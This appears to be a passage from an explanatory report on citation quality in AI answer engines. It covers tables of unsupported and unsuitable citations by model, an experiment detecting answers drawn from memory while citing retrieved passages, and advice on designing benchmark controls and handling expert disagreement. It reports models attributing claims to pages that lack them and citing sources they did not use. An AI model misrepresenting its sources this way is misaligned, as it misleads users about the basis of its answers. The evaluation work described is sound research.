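A suitable source is little help if the answer misrepresents it, so Seo and colleagues had a model compare the text attached to each citation with the cited page. The page didn't support the text in 30.6% of cases, and usually the main claim didn't appear there. The table gives percentages for five of the ten models. The last column also counts citations to pages with the wrong purpose, such as an advertisement cited for a plain fact.

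| Model | Citations to unsuitable sources | Citations the source doesn't support | Answers with at least one failed citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 42.3 | 84.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7 | 13.1 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5 | 30.0 | 82.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.6 | 42.6 | 96.1 |

GPT-5 chose the best sources but often credited them with things they didn't contain, while the Claude models did roughly the reverse. A single score for citation quality would have hidden this difference. Citing more also worsens a model's result in the last column. Sonnet's citations failed about as often as Haiku's, but Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer and Haiku averaged 5.3, so more of Sonnet's answers contained at least one bad citation.

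The comparison between companies may favor Anthropic. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers judged the two sentences before each citation marker. For Anthropic, they judged the text in a field called "cited_text", which its software returns with each citation. In the one Claude citation they print, this text matches the web page word for word. If the field usually quotes the page instead of Claude's own sentence, Claude will look more faithful than it is.

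Failing this check doesn't mean that a claim is false. In one case, a Grok model correctly described the design of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that didn't include those details. The model probably had them in memory already. A model can also answer from memory and then find a page that agrees, in which case the citation passes the check even though the model didn't use the page to produce its answer.

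*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models answer from memory while citing a page. The researchers gave six open models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. They didn't test commercial products because their analysis needed probabilities that those products don't reveal. When an answer contained a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model then gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

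Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Standard software for checking whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory.

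A low rate in this test isn't necessarily good, because the edited passages were false. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could give the original number without any passages in 220 cases, yet it adopted the false number in 191 of them, or 87%. In a matched test of switching, those would be unwarranted switches. The 14-billion-parameter model did better in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, where it reported the number in the passage, gave the one it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers' main figures count these answers as coming from the passages.

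The method works only when the answer and the passages share a number. It also doesn't rate sources or vary their names, so it doesn't give separate results for Wikipedia and forum pages. A builder could get separate results by running the same edits twice, once with the passage labelled as an encyclopedia article and once as a forum post.

### Controls for a test of open-edit sources

A test of how a system weighs wikis and forums needs several pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair should differ in only one respect. Otherwise the system can pass for the wrong reason.

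| Control | The pair of cases | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | A real bridge and an imaginary one | Answering from memory |
| Document order | The same documents in both orders | Favouring whichever comes first or last |
| Style and source label | The same label on formal and casual text | Mistaking good prose for a good source |
| Copies | Three reprints of one report and three independent reports | Counting copies as confirmation |
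| Revisions | A wiki's current text and the text that editors replaced | Repeating an error after its correction |
| Prestige | A forum post that is right against an institution that is wrong, and the reverse | Always siding with the institution |

The switching test is harder to run with invented facts, because a system has no existing belief about an imaginary bridge. The tester can supply one by giving the system an article with the old figure before adding the update. Some questions should still be about real facts, to test when the system trusts its own memory.

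When a test compares revisions, the newest text shouldn't always be the right answer, or a system could pass by picking the latest date. The latest edit could be a well-referenced correction in half the cases and an unexplained change by a new account in the rest, where the system should prefer the older text. The system should receive the same information about both edits that it would have in normal use, including who made them and which sources they cite.

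Cases in which the forum is right also need to include evidence that makes its answer more credible. Suppose an invented manufacturer says that its dishwasher's door seal lasts ten years, but its page predates the machine, and 14 owners separately describe leaks within two years, with photographs and purchase dates. A careful reader would conclude that early leaks happen. In the matching case, the 14 posts come from accounts created on the same day and use nearly the same wording, while the manufacturer's page includes test results for that machine. If the system had only the sources' names, favouring the manufacturer would be reasonable, and marking that as a mistake would reward guessing.

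When testers change a fact in a document, they have to change every mention of it. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. Depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the answers they had attributed to memory. Correcting this roughly halved their estimates.

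The size of the change matters too. The seven-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Testers should make the false update about as plausible as the true one, or the system may reject it without considering the source.

### When experts disagree about a source

In every such test, someone must decide which source should prevail. For invented cases, the tester can state each source's record in the prompt and calculate the correct probability, as Shao and colleagues did in their tests of double counting. Experts then have nothing to disagree about, but the result shows only how well the system uses a record it is given.

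Real sources have no agreed record of reliability, and averaging experts' opinions of them can hide how much the experts disagree. To check their suitability table, Seo and colleagues asked ten experts in each subject to rate the six kinds of publisher. The reliability of the ten experts' average, where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.98 for medicine and 0.90 for everyday topics. Those figures correspond to about 0.83 and 0.46 for a single expert. On everyday topics, one expert's rating of a source is therefore a poor guide to another's, even though the averages are fairly stable.

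Seo and colleagues accept that reasonable experts might choose different scores. They suggest asking 20 to 50 experts per subject and publishing the spread of their answers. A builder could then score each version of a system against each expert separately. If one version does better by nearly every expert's standard, the builder can choose it without settling the experts' dispute. If the ranking of the versions changes from expert to expert, the test hasn't shown which is better.

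The researchers tried something similar by changing which scores counted as failures, then ranking the models and the question categories by how often a citation failed on suitability, support and purpose together. When only the lowest suitability score counted as a failure, the ranking of the models still broadly matched the original, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation for the categories was 0.07, so which categories looked most dangerous depended almost entirely on the cutoff.

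If six of ten experts would trust a local archive over a forum, the 60% measures their preference, not the archive's chance of being right. The experts may disagree about how accurate the archive is, which a builder can investigate by checking a sample of its claims. They may instead disagree about how much certainty the question requires. Checking claims can't settle that, so the tester has to state what the answer is for before asking which source should prevail. When informed experts still disagree, the answer key should accept a qualified answer that explains the dispute, and the tester should report those cases separately.

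The wording of the task can also create disagreement. Abbas and colleagues asked three people whether a model's answers had come from the passages or from its memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic labels on 20 of 116 answers. In 18 of those, the automatic label was "passage" but the majority chose "memory", mostly because a plainly false answer looked to them like the model's own mistake. This confusion would be less likely if people were asked separately whether the answer is true, whether the source supports it, and whether the system was right to rely on that source.
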